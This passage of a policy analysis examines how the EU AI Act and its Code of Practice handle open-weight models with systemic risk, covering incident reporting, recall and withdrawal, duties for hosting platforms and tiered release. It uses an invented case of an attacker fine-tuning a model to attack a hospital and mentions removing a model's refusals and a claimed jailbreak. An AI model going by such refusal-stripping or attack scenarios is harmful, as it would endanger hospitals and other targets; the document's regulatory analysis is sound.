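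Authorities may already have much of the missing information. A large hospital in the EU normally has to warn its national cybersecurity authority of a significant incident within 24 hours, under the NIS2 cybersecurity law. The police have the server, and the provider has the original weights for comparison. But the Code binds only its signatories, so it can't require the police or the cybersecurity authority to tell a provider that its model was involved. The AI Office is better placed than any provider to bring this information together, and it could begin by asking national authorities to record the name of any AI model found in an investigation.

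The AI Office will also have to adjust its questions. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. Those companies can search their own records for an answer, but the provider of a model with public weights can only give the number of incidents it has heard about and describe how thoroughly it looked.

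## What can corrective action, withdrawal and recall mean for published weights?

In the invented hospital case, the provider hears about the attack six months late, when many people may already have its weights. It must tell the AI Office what it has done or intends to do in response. The provider doesn't know who has copies and can't make anyone give them up, so it can't run a recall like a carmaker that writes to registered owners and replaces faulty brakes. It still has useful options, but most of them protect potential victims without changing existing copies.

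### Reporting a corrective measure and taking one

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider to report "possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, but doesn't by itself require the provider to carry them out. Under Article 20, by contrast, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

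Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission's text of the Code's safety chapter adds that signatories must address serious incidents "as appropriate". If the risks are no longer acceptable, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The Code lists changing the licence as one example of a restriction.

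Neither the Act nor the Code defines withdrawal or recall for a model. The definitions in Article 3 are about AI systems:

- Recall, under Article 3(16), is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once deployers have it.
- Withdrawal, under Article 3(17), is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market.

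The AI Office would presumably apply these definitions to models by analogy. Withdrawal then makes reasonable sense for open weights, because the provider can take down its download page, close its API and ask hosting companies to stop offering the model.

Recall fits less well, because someone who sends a file back still has a copy. The Act's definition is broader than the one in general EU product law, which covers only returning the product. It also includes attempts to disable a model's use, so a provider could ask its known business users to switch the model off, and that would count. Private hobbyists fall outside the definition, since the term "deployer" excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

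Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a provider can recall a model even if some copies survive. But the measure presumably needs some prospect of working. Asking thousands of anonymous downloaders to delete their files would be hard to describe as a serious recall.

### What the Commission can request under Article 93

Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

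- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) mitigation, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) covers documentation, copyright and the appointment of EU representatives. It leaves out Article 55, which contains all the duties specific to systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore can't use point (a) to request, for example, that a provider start tracking incidents.

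The Commission can still enforce Article 55 despite the omission. It can demand information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, and the evaluation may justify a request for mitigation under point (b). It can also fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55, because Article 101 covers any infringement of the relevant provisions. Ignoring a request under Article 93 is a separate ground for a fine, so these requests are close to orders.

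Point (c) does not mention an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission needs more evidence to request a better safeguard than to request a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since the measure has to be necessary and appropriate.

Open weights make one part of the process, evaluation, easier. The AI Office can download the published version, remove its refusals and test it without waiting for the provider to grant access. It would still need the provider's help to examine unpublished versions or the training data.

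#### Has the Commission used these powers?

On 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about the recent hacks by AI agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it could evaluate models, require mitigation and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw, or even recall AI models" (Agence France-Presse, in Naharnet's *Get AI models 'under control', EU tells tech firms after hacks*, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

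Regnier described a power without announcing its use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its enforcement powers in August, to demand information. More than 30 providers received requests, and Cornelißen notes that most had no existing informal contacts with the AI Office. Several open-weight developers could fit that description, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

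The Commission sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. There is no public sign that the Commission has requested a measure under Article 93 from anyone, though it may have started a confidential dialogue with a provider.

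The Commission's pace is a problem for open weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model on its own service. The model was arguably on the EU market during those 12 days, so the Commission could in principle have asked Moonshot to restrict availability by holding the weights back. It would have had to act much faster than it has with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose replies it was still assessing about two months after its requests.

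Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Once the weights are public, the provider can offer little that would affect existing copies, but it can make valuable commitments about its next model, such as waiting longer before publishing the weights or giving government testers private access.

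Soares quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But Pandit warns that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He thinks regulators should clarify which mitigations they could require, which might include limits on a model's internet access. If a model has been downloaded, whoever runs it would have to apply that limit.

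### The steps available after the hospital attack

The police took at least one copy of the altered model out of service when they seized the attacker's server in the hospital case, which the provider could not have done. But the attacker may have kept a backup or shared the model, and anyone else can repeat the fine-tuning.

| Step | General effect | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the repository | Stops downloads from the official page | Low, since the original weights are already widespread |
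| Ask hosts to remove copies | Makes the model harder to find or rent | Moderate if someone has uploaded the altered copy |
| Change the licence for later versions | Sets new terms for people who take those versions | Almost none |
| Publish a safer version | Helps users who choose to switch | Low, since an attacker can keep the old one |
| Warn companies that build on the model | Lets them check their products and accounts | Moderate |
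| Supply detection tools | Helps defenders recognise similar attacks | Potentially high |
| Help likely victims fix flaws | Closes the openings an attacker needs | High, whichever model the attacker uses |

Deleting the repository is the most visible step, but it removes a place to post warnings and will lead some users to unofficial copies that are harder to trust. The provider could instead keep the page, add a prominent warning and require people to identify themselves before downloading. If the original model adds little to existing hacking tools, one attack may not justify even these measures.

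#### Removing copies from hosts

A request to hosts is more useful when it identifies a particular file. If the attacker's altered copy is on Hugging Face, the provider can ask the platform to remove it without affecting legitimate users of the original. A host can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, and uploaders often name the model they started from, which helps to find related versions. Neither method will find a copy disguised by slight changes and a new name.

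Companies that run models for customers can also stop serving one. This matters most for a model like Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own hardware. If the ten largest hosts agreed to stop offering it, many people would lose access at once. But a host with a valid licence may see no reason to give up a profitable service, and its customers may be using the model for ordinary work.

The licence usually gives the provider little leverage. The Apache 2.0 licence, common for open models, grants irrevocable copyright permission to anyone who follows its terms. A provider can choose stricter terms for its next version but can't impose them on people who already have the old one. Some custom licences give the provider more control. Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta would therefore have a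 claim against an attacker it could identify, though the police would usually have stronger grounds to act.

#### Protecting the next victim

Unlike an ordinary criminal's notes, the seized weights can be run, so the provider can watch the altered model attack an isolated replica of a hospital network. Security teams can then look for traces that also appear in real attacks, such as an unusual sequence of commands or a tool that the model tends to write in the same way. The provider could send these traces to national cybersecurity authorities, which can alert hospitals. An attacker may change the model's instructions to avoid detection, so defenders would need to update their detection tools.

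The same experiments show which flaws the model finds. The provider can privately report these flaws to the makers of the affected software and give them time to fix them before publishing details. It could also offer hospitals free use of its own service to search their systems for similar weaknesses.

Patching hospital systems takes time. Some medical equipment runs old software that the manufacturer no longer updates, and staff can't just switch off a scanner that patients need. Where no update exists, a hospital may have to separate the equipment from the rest of its network. The provider can help identify the problem but can seldom make the repair itself.

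Warning companies that build on the model would also be worthwhile, because they may have noticed similar requests from their own customers, or the hacking agents they offer for legitimate security tests may have weak access controls. If the incident had come from a fault in the original model, such as an agent deleting patient records by mistake, this warning would be the most urgent step. A safer version would also help much more than it would here, because honest users want their software to work properly.

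### What happened when developers removed their models

On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It removed the weights from Hugging Face within about a day, saying it had forgotten to complete a required test for toxic output. By then others had copied the models, and they uploaded them again. Copies remained available on Hugging Face well into 2025, and commercial hosts offered the largest model. Microsoft does not appear to have published an official replacement.

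This case shows how quickly copies spread, but it is weak evidence of how far a determined provider could limit them. Hosts had little reason to remove the copies, because Microsoft had skipped a test but hadn't found a serious danger, and the licence allowed people to keep sharing the files.

Meta had a better legal basis for removal when the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. It had given access only to approved researchers, under a licence that barred them from sharing the weights. Meta sent takedown notices, including one against a GitHub project that helped people download the files, but the weights kept circulating through BitTorrent.

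Runway released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in October 2022. It deleted the official copy from Hugging Face in late August 2024 without giving a public reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported that the dataset the model's training images came from included links to child sexual abuse material. The dataset's maker released a cleaned version around the time Runway deleted its copy of the model, but this didn't change models already trained on the original dataset.

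Volunteers put up a mirror under a similar name. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy. The deletion therefore inconvenienced many legitimate users but did not stop anyone who had already downloaded the model from using it to make abusive images. The licence asked users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but Runway had no practical way to enforce this.

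A provider has longer to correct a mistake with a larger model, because the weights take longer to download. At one gigabit per second, downloading the largest WizardLM-2 model takes about 40 minutes, while Kimi K3's 5.6 terabytes would take over 12 hours. A data centre with a connection ten times faster could copy K3 in about an hour and a quarter. Deleting the weights of a model this large within the first hour might therefore prevent most copying, but by the next day it would probably be too late.

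#### Italy's action against DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italian users' personal data, found the answer inadequate and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing those data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The weights of its R1 model, which DeepSeek had published on 20 January, remained available for download.

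Italy blocked DeepSeek's app to protect personal data, but the weights of its R1 model remained available to download. The Brussels think tank CEPS, in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), presents this as evidence that rules are hard to enforce against a foreign developer whose model is a downloadable file. That is true of a ban on the model itself, but the weights' availability did not defeat the purpose of Italy's order, because people could run R1 on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek.

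#### A shutdown of hosted models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic said on 12 June that it would "abruptly disable" the models for all users, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. CEPS reports that the models were Mythos and Fable 5, and that the order responded to a claimed jailbreak and came three days after Fable 5's public release.

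Anthropic could cut off users everywhere because the models ran on servers it controlled. If it had published Fable 5's weights on release day, the same order would have closed its own service, but copies downloaded over those three days would have stayed in use. But hosting also meant that European companies and public bodies lost access because of another government's decision, which is one reason some of them prefer models they can run themselves.

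### Can an incident ever be resolved?

Signatories update the AI Office every four weeks until an incident is resolved. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved when the signatory has taken corrective steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

Under this definition, the incident was not resolved when the hospital reopened in March, because the provider hadn't yet adopted any measures. The 60-day period for the final report can't begin until the provider has learned of the attack and responded to it.

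Suppose the provider files its initial report on 16 September, as it must if the two-day deadline applies. It must then file updates by 14 October and 11 November. Suppose that by 20 November it has helped software makers fix the flaws, given detection tools to the authorities and reassessed the model's risks. If these measures are adequate, the incident is resolved and the final report is due by 19 January.

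The hospital has still lost some patient records permanently, but that doesn't keep the incident open, because the provider has to rectify the harm only "if possible". The definition also doesn't require every altered copy to disappear. The provider must have adopted measures that mitigate the risk, which means reducing it, not necessarily eliminating it. If someone uses the same copy against another hospital a year later, that is better treated as a new incident than as proof that the old one never ended.

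However, the words "if possible" apply to repairing the harm, not to mitigating the risk. On a literal reading, if a provider can't reduce the risk at all, the incident stays unresolved and the monthly reports continue indefinitely. This should be rare, since even a provider with no control over the copies can usually help potential victims. After an incident involving biological weapons, for instance, it could warn companies that make DNA to order about the sequences involved. If such measures are too weak to count as real mitigation, continued reporting would be justified.

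A provider has an incentive to declare an incident resolved early, because that ends the regular updates. Deleting a web page should not be enough to resolve an incident if the deletion has little effect on the risk. The AI Office can ask what each measure was meant to change and what evidence the provider has that it worked. Resolving the incident doesn't make the model's overall risk acceptable. If the attack undermined the case for publishing the weights, the provider still has to update its Model Report, even though it can't undo publication.

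### Should hosts have duties too?

Article 93 is addressed to providers, so it doesn't let the Commission order Hugging Face to remove a copy that somebody else uploaded. In June 2026, CEPS proposed imposing duties on platforms that distribute models in Europe, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, because most files pass through them. It also wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' assessments.

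CEPS doesn't specify what the platforms would have to do. Under a limited duty, the AI Office could notify a host about a dangerous file, and the host would have to remove exact copies and versions openly derived from it. The host could leave a warning on the page and tell the AI Office roughly how many people had downloaded the file. A more demanding duty would require hosts to check, before publishing a very large model, that its developer had completed its risk assessment.

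Rules for hosts can't achieve a complete recall, because people can move the files elsewhere. CEPS itself points out that weights spread across mirrors, torrents and repositories in several countries. Developers don't need a central platform even for the first upload, as Mistral showed when it released Mixtral through BitTorrent. A user outside the EU can also download a model from a Chinese repository and send it to someone inside the EU.

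Withdrawal and recall could still reduce use, because many people will not search for a torrent or pay to store several terabytes. They would most affect casual users and businesses, which need a reliable supplier and want to stay within the law. But most of these users are not the ones who worry the AI Office. A hacking group that wants a particular model will try harder to find it, and a state certainly has the means to do so.

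If hosts faced large fines for missing a disguised copy of a dangerous model, they would probably also remove harmless models that resembled it. Large companies could afford lawyers and scanning systems more easily than a university archive or a small competitor. If hosts also had to judge whether a model posed a systemic risk, they would often lack the expertise and test data to do so.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some idea of how to limit these problems. It requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act promptly, but governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users upload. It is unclear whether a request to a provider under Article 93 would make other people's copies of its model illegal content. New legislation could settle this and let the AI Office send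 hosts a reasoned notice that uploaders could appeal.

A duty to act on such notices seems worthwhile if its limits are clear. It would require little of hosts in most years but could matter a great deal in the first hours after a very large model is released by mistake. Advance checks by hosts are harder to defend, because they would burden every large release, and a developer determined to avoid them could publish elsewhere.

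### How two other laws deal with copies nobody controls

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act faces a similar problem with open-source software, which anyone can copy and alter. The Act doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It places lighter duties on "stewards", the foundations and other bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they are exempt from the Act's fines.

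Companies that sell products have the heavier duties. A company that builds an open-source component into a router must deal with security flaws in the whole router, including that component, normally for at least five years. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must also tell the component's maintainer. The company that has the relationship with the customer is therefore responsible for getting the repair to them.

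This would be a sensible way to divide the work when an open model has a fault. The original provider would supply the fix and explain the problem, and hosts and companies that build products could install the corrected version. It would help much less with misuse, because the hospital's attacker is the user and doesn't want the model repaired. A provider of a commercial systemic-risk model also wouldn't be entitled to the stewards' lighter treatment, since the AI Act has no steward category.

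California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". After open-source developers objected, legislators made clear that this covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. A developer would therefore not have broken the shutdown rule if someone else kept running a downloaded copy.

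The bill would still have required developers to consider those copies before release, by taking reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling catastrophic harm, including through later modifications. Article 93 does not explicitly limit measures to copies the company controls, but its requirement that measures be necessary and appropriate probably has a similar effect. The Commission could hardly justify fining a company for failing to delete files from other people's computers, but it could fine one for ignoring a request to close its own API or take down its download page, or for having published the weights without adequately assessing the risk.

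## Is it coherent to apply these duties to open-weight providers?

Most of the duties in Article 55 don't require a provider to control the copies of its model, so they can still apply when the provider can no longer delete, repair or monitor most of those copies. This weakens the objection that the law should either release such a provider from its later duties or forbid publication outright. But there is still a gap if a published model turns out to be more dangerous than a careful provider expected, because the provider may have broken no rule and still have no way to bring the risk back down.

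### The argument in four premises

1. The duties in Article 55 last for the model's whole lifecycle, including its use by other people.
2. Only someone who controls the copies in use can carry out some of these duties.
3. Publishing the weights ends the provider's control over those copies.
4. The law should not demand the impossible.

If all four are true, there are two possible conclusions. One is that the affected duties lapse when the weights become public, so a provider can escape them by releasing its model. The other is that the provider is in breach from that day on, so the Act implicitly bans open-weight systemic-risk models.

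If the duties lapsed on publication, the law would reward the least reversible kind of release. Reading them instead as an implicit ban on publication is hard to reconcile with Article 53(2), which denies open-source models with systemic risk an exemption from documentation duties. Legislators would have had little need for that rule if nobody could lawfully publish such models.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) objects that the Act's risk-management duties for high-risk systems last for the whole life cycle, which for research would include "maintenance after publication". It adds that general-purpose models face similar requirements. A university team that publishes a model alongside a paper usually moves on to its next project and may have no budget to maintain the model.

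### Which duties need control over the copies?

The premise that the duties last for a model's entire lifecycle is mostly right. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, and a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's safety chapter calls for appropriate measures "along the entire model lifecycle". But another recital makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risks at each point in that lifecycle, so a duty can last for years and require less over time. The security commitment ends when the weights are published.

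The premise about control is true of only a few duties:

| What the provider has to do | What it needs | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Retest the model as tools and methods improve | Its own copy of the weights | Possible |
| Keep the Model Report up to date | Test results and outside information | Possible |
| Track and report serious incidents | Information from victims, hosts and the police | Possible, with gaps |
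| Warn others and help likely victims | Knowledge of the model | Possible |
| Block a user or correct the model's behaviour | Control over the copy in use | Only on the provider's own service |
| Bring the risk back down if it becomes unacceptable | Often control over every dangerous copy | Sometimes impossible |

The argument is strongest for the last row. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement mitigations throughout the lifecycle "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". If a published model becomes much more dangerous, its provider may be unable to keep those risks acceptable. The provider would probably not be in breach, because the commitment requires only "appropriate" mitigations and a measure that can't work is not appropriate, but people would still be at risk.

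Measure 4.2 fits open weights better than Commitment 5 does. It requires a signatory to ensure that the risks are and will remain acceptable "prior to proceeding", and it refers to the signatory's own decisions to develop, supply or use the model. After publication, the signatory can still decide whether to keep running its own service or offering the download, but it can no longer decide what happens to copies on other people's servers.

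A provider keeps some control after publishing a model's weights, because it still runs its own service and has some influence over others who host the model. But it loses control over the people who most want to avoid that control, so what remains doesn't make it coherent to require the provider to contain a serious misuse risk.

### Can a provider plead an impossibility it chose?

Civil lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to take proper care. A haulier usually promises that the goods will arrive, while a doctor promises competent treatment but not a cure. Most of Article 55 resembles the doctor's duty, since mitigating a risk means reducing it and keeping track of incidents means looking for them properly. On this view, the law doesn't require providers to do the impossible.

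Even where a duty is worded more strictly, a provider would struggle to argue that compliance is impossible. EU law generally accepts force majeure only for abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances outside a company's control, whose effects it could not have avoided despite all due care. A provider that uploads its own weights chooses when to release them, and it is well known that they cannot be recalled afterwards.

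This reply seems to lead to the hidden ban in some cases but not all. A company that shreds records it must keep for ten years can't excuse itself by saying that the records are gone, because the shredding was the breach. Publishing weights would be a similar breach if the provider needed control over the copies to keep the risk acceptable and could have foreseen this. But if a sound assessment shows that the risk is acceptable even when strangers modify the model freely, the provider doesn't need that control, and giving it up would not be a similar breach.

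EU law already imposes roughly similar duties on another irreversible release, that of genetically modified crops. Under Directive 2001/18, a company must assess the environmental risks before marketing such a crop and monitor the effects afterwards. If new information about the risks emerges, the company must take the necessary protective measures and inform the authorities. It isn't expected to recover all the pollen the crop has spread. The big difference is that, unlike a model provider, the seed company needs the authorities' consent before release.

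### Stolen weights as a test case

Losing control of a model's weights can't end the provider's duties. If thieves copied the weights of a closed model and shared them as a torrent, the company couldn't retrieve the copies, watch their use or repair them. If that ended its duties, it could stop tracking incidents on the day of the theft, just when the AI Office most needed the information. The theft would normally count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory has to report within five days, and the company would have new reasons to reassess the risk because of the stolen copies.

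Providers of closed models face the same difficulty, on a smaller scale, once an API has returned its output. If a closed model writes a working exploit for a customer, the provider can close the customer's account, but the customer still has the exploit.

Theft and publication differ in ways that affect what the law can fairly expect. A provider whose weights are stolen didn't choose to lose control of them, so if its security was adequate, it can argue more convincingly that compliance is impossible. It also has a clear legal basis for asking hosts to remove the copies, while most open licences allow people to share them. And it can guard against theft by keeping attackers out, whereas an open-weight provider's only comparable chance to prevent the loss of control is when it decides whether to publish.

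Commitment 6 of the Code lasts until a model's weights "are made publicly available for download", and doesn't specify by whom. On a literal reading, a thief's upload ends the company's security commitment for that model. It could also exempt other companies' weaker models, because the Code exempts models weaker than a downloadable one, however that model's weights became public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, repeats this comparison. A company that adopted this language would be wise to specify that leaked models don't count. Otherwise one theft could lower the required protection across the industry, and if takedown notices later made the leaked model hard to find, it would be unclear whether the commitment applied again.

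### Three ways to read the duties

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January after a careful assessment. In June, outside researchers find a cheap way to make the model much better at planning a biological attack. What the company must do depends on how one reads the duties:

| Reading | Was publication lawful? | What must the company do in June? |
|---|---|---|
| The duties fall mainly before release | Yes, if the assessment was sound | Tell the AI Office what it knows, and little else |
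| The duties continue, within the company's means | Yes, if the assessment was sound | Reassess the model, update its report, consider closing the official download, and warn the authorities and companies that make DNA to order |
| Publication is barred above some risk level | Only if the risk was acceptable after allowing for such improvements | The same, and probably keep its next comparable model private |

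#### The duties fall mainly before release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, come closest to this reading. They say the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and so encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. The full assessment before launch and the end of the security commitment when the weights are published both support this reading.

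This is a fair description of the duties' emphasis, but it goes too far as a limit on them, because the final Code does not exempt open-weight models from monitoring or incident reporting. The Act also uses different wording for duties that must be finished before launch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Article 17(1)(f), a rule for high-risk systems, which refers to data operations performed before a system goes on the market and for that purpose. This wording arguably makes the Act's data-quality duties static requirements. Article 55 has no such wording and explicitly mentions use.

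#### The duties continue, within the provider's means

The Commission's guidelines support this reading most clearly, since they call for continuous assessment and mitigation but also for proportionate measures. The Code's incident rules also fit it, because a signatory reports to the best of its knowledge.

Under Measure 3.5, as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), signatories must carry out "appropriate" monitoring to find out whether a current model's risk has become unacceptable, but use "best efforts" to gather information for their forecasts of when more dangerous models will arrive. The drafters evidently reserved the softer phrase for the less urgent purpose. An open-weight provider therefore can't satisfy the AI Office just by showing that it tried, because its methods also have to suit a model that strangers run.

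The Code's chairs and vice-chairs clearly expected some signatories to publish the weights of systemic-risk models, because the chapter lists withholding the weights "initially" as a possible safeguard and accepts downloadable weights as a form of access for evaluators. Their accompanying statement doesn't mention open weights, and the three models it names as examples of the most advanced (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) were all closed.

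#### Publication is barred above some risk level

No official document states such a ban, but the acceptance rule in Measure 4.2 can produce one for a particular model. The recital on the precautionary principle, which covers risks that science can't yet fully assess, also supports this result. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), about a protein-design model, adds that a typical mitigation under Article 55 would be to restrict who can access a model. Publishing the weights instead lets anyone access it. However, the paper doesn't claim that the Act restricts ESM3, because it finds that the current rules probably fail to classify ESM3 as a systemic-risk model.

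Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should open a model only if there is credible evidence that it is safe. This rule would have a similar effect, but they offer it as future policy, not as an interpretation of the Act. Hugging Face, by contrast, has asked for fewer compulsory risks, which would make such a ban less likely, but it hasn't argued that the duties end at publication.

The weak point of this reading is the level itself. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves key decisions about what systemic risk means to private companies. Two companies with similar models could then reach opposite conclusions about publication while both following the Code. Something like this happened in 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as possibly carrying a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's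 updated R1, whose weights were public, scored higher on general benchmarks that July. R1 may still have been less useful for making weapons, but nobody outside the companies could compare the two on the same test.

These three readings can be combined, and together they fit the text better than any one of them alone. Under the combined reading, the provider's main duty is to assess the model before release. Some assessments will find that the model should not be published, and providers of the remaining models will have a smaller set of duties after release. The company still has no real remedy in June if it could not have anticipated the new method through a careful assessment.

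### Does publishing the weights make compliance easier?

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its visible reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights provides the first two, since evaluators who run the model themselves can read everything it produces. They can also study the model's internal activity, which Appendix 3.4 lists among the kinds of access that evaluations before release may need, and which companies rarely offer through an API.

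The third kind of access is harder to provide, because publishing the ordinary model doesn't give evaluators any internal version without refusals that the provider has. Evaluators can usually train the refusals away themselves, but this takes skill and may cause damage that the provider's own version doesn't have.

Researchers can download the weights for free, but they still have to pay for the computing power to run the model. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running Kimi K3 on 70 chips around the clock for 20 days would cost about $67,000, which few university groups can pay for one study. A provider that wanted to meet the purpose of Measure 3.5 could lend computing power or offer free credits on its own service.

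Closed providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and their disclosure policies can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. With open weights, researchers need no such protection to keep their access. But the provider loses the chance to fix a flaw before the findings appear, and attackers can read the findings too.

The loss of logs and access control matters more than these advantages. Outside testing shows what a model can do, but even many good evaluations of K3 would not reveal a hidden attack like the one Anthropic found in its logs. Evaluation also improves a closed model while it is in service, whereas most of the benefit for an open model goes to the next release. Openness therefore makes it easier to meet the duty to evaluate but harder to meet the duties to mitigate risks and track incidents.

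### Open-weight providers in practice

Mistral is an obvious signatory to examine because open weights are central to its strategy. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that it had published only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of the model's capabilities. Their account predates the Act's model duties, so it is poor evidence of what Mistral does now. The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Mistral treats publishing the weights as a separate decision, or even whether any of its models counts as a systemic-risk model.

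Among the signatories, OpenAI has given the fullest public account of deciding whether to release a model's weights. The model was gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI delayed for safety reasons. These duties probably didn't apply to gpt-oss, yet it is the best public example of how to meet them with open weights. Meta, which hasn't signed, released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

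Non-signatories appear to face much the same questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This goes a little further than the European Commission's official position that the Code doesn't extend the Act's obligations. Mätzler's firm may also have reasons to describe expectations as strict, because it sells compliance services.

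#### The information requests of August 2026

In August, the AI Office sent two kinds of requests, which some reports have conflated. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security and safety. The Commission left out other developers because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

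It isn't publicly known whether any open-weight provider received the safety questions. Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, says the recipients came from several regions and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but notes that the Commission released no full list.

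Virkkunen described four subjects of the Commission's questions: how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. For a provider of open weights, the theft question mainly concerns unreleased versions, the evaluator question is easy to answer, and the monitoring question is the difficult one. Asking about monitoring shows that the Commission thinks the duties continue after launch, although it may have had closed models in mind.

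A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it still doesn't reply. The fine could be hard to collect if the company has few assets in the EU.

The AI Office sent its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews's reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Özcan and colleagues had warned of a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while similarly capable open models face very little. The public record so far is consistent with that warning, but a simpler explanation is that the incidents involved these two companies' agents and the companies had records the Office could request.

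#### EU tests of Chinese models

*EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the EU was testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can and can't do. Chang presents the tests as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity risks from AI, so they may not be formal evaluations under Article 92. Informal tests can't by themselves justify a request for mitigation, though they might persuade the Commission to open a formal evaluation.

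Tests like these require staff but no help from the developer. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended an AI safety unit of 100.

EuroProspects reports that 88% of Chinese open-source models are accessible in the EU but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. These figures predate enforcement and concern transparency, so they don't show how many developers neglect Article 55. They do suggest that a developer's absence from the list of signatories rarely keeps its models out of the EU.

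### Proposed repairs

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown the model to be safe. Evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute would define risk thresholds and tests for specific threats. The developer would then make a safety case, which sets out precise claims about the model, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a similar scheme with stricter conditions for more capable models.

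Tiered release accepts that providers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so it requires them to meet conditions before publishing. The Code already requires risk tiers, but each company defines its own. Common tiers would answer Carey's criticism and make it harder for one company to publish what another holds back as too dangerous. They would also need tests that evaluators trust, so Hugging Face's objection that the science is unsettled still applies. Common tiers would not address models that are already public.

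Transformer also raises the possibility that developers will one day give some weights only to verified recipients. This challenges the premise about control, since the provider would know who held each copy and could require holders to keep logs and report incidents. Meta tried a version of this with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked. The approach might work better with a few dozen recipients and proper security, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense and would lose many of the benefits of openness.

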